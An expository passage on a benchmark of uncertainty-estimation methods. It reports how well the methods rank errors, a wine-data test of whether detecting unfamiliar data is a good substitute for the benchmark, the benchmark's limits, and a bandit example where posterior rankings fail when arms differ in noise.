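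The methods' estimates had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with this measure. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best, and evidential learning was among the worst. Every method tracked the posterior variance better than it tracked the full measure, so all of them tended to miss errors in their own predictions.

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether recognising unfamiliar data is a good substitute for the benchmark. They trained the methods on white wines and asked which ones reported more uncertainty for red wines. The ranking matched the benchmark's when the red wines lay far from the training data, but the match largely disappeared when they compared red and white wines at similar distances from it.

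All the noise in the benchmark is Gaussian, so it doesn't test how any method handles heavy-tailed data, such as a jackpot. It also scores only the order of the uncertainty estimates, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too small could still get a perfect score. Wizgall and colleagues chose this because the scale of the uncertainty depends on a loss function that the methods aren't given, and because many uses require only a reliable order.

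For some uses, the reported uncertainty only has to rank cases correctly. A team that can review 50 of 1,000 cases a day only needs to know which 50 are the most uncertain. The magnitude also has to be right when a rule compares uncertainty with a fixed cost or with the gap between two arms.

The Gaussian posterior with an assumed variance of 1 is far too narrow for the jackpot arm. It still ranks several jackpot arms correctly by uncertainty, because their true standard errors also depend only on how often the agent has pulled each one. The ranking becomes unreliable when arms differ in noise. After 1,000 pulls of the jackpot arm and 100 of the safe arm, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.03 for the jackpot arm and 0.1 for the safe arm. The true standard errors are 1 and 0, so a team that followed the posterior's ranking would review the safe arm first when it should start with the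 jackpot arm.
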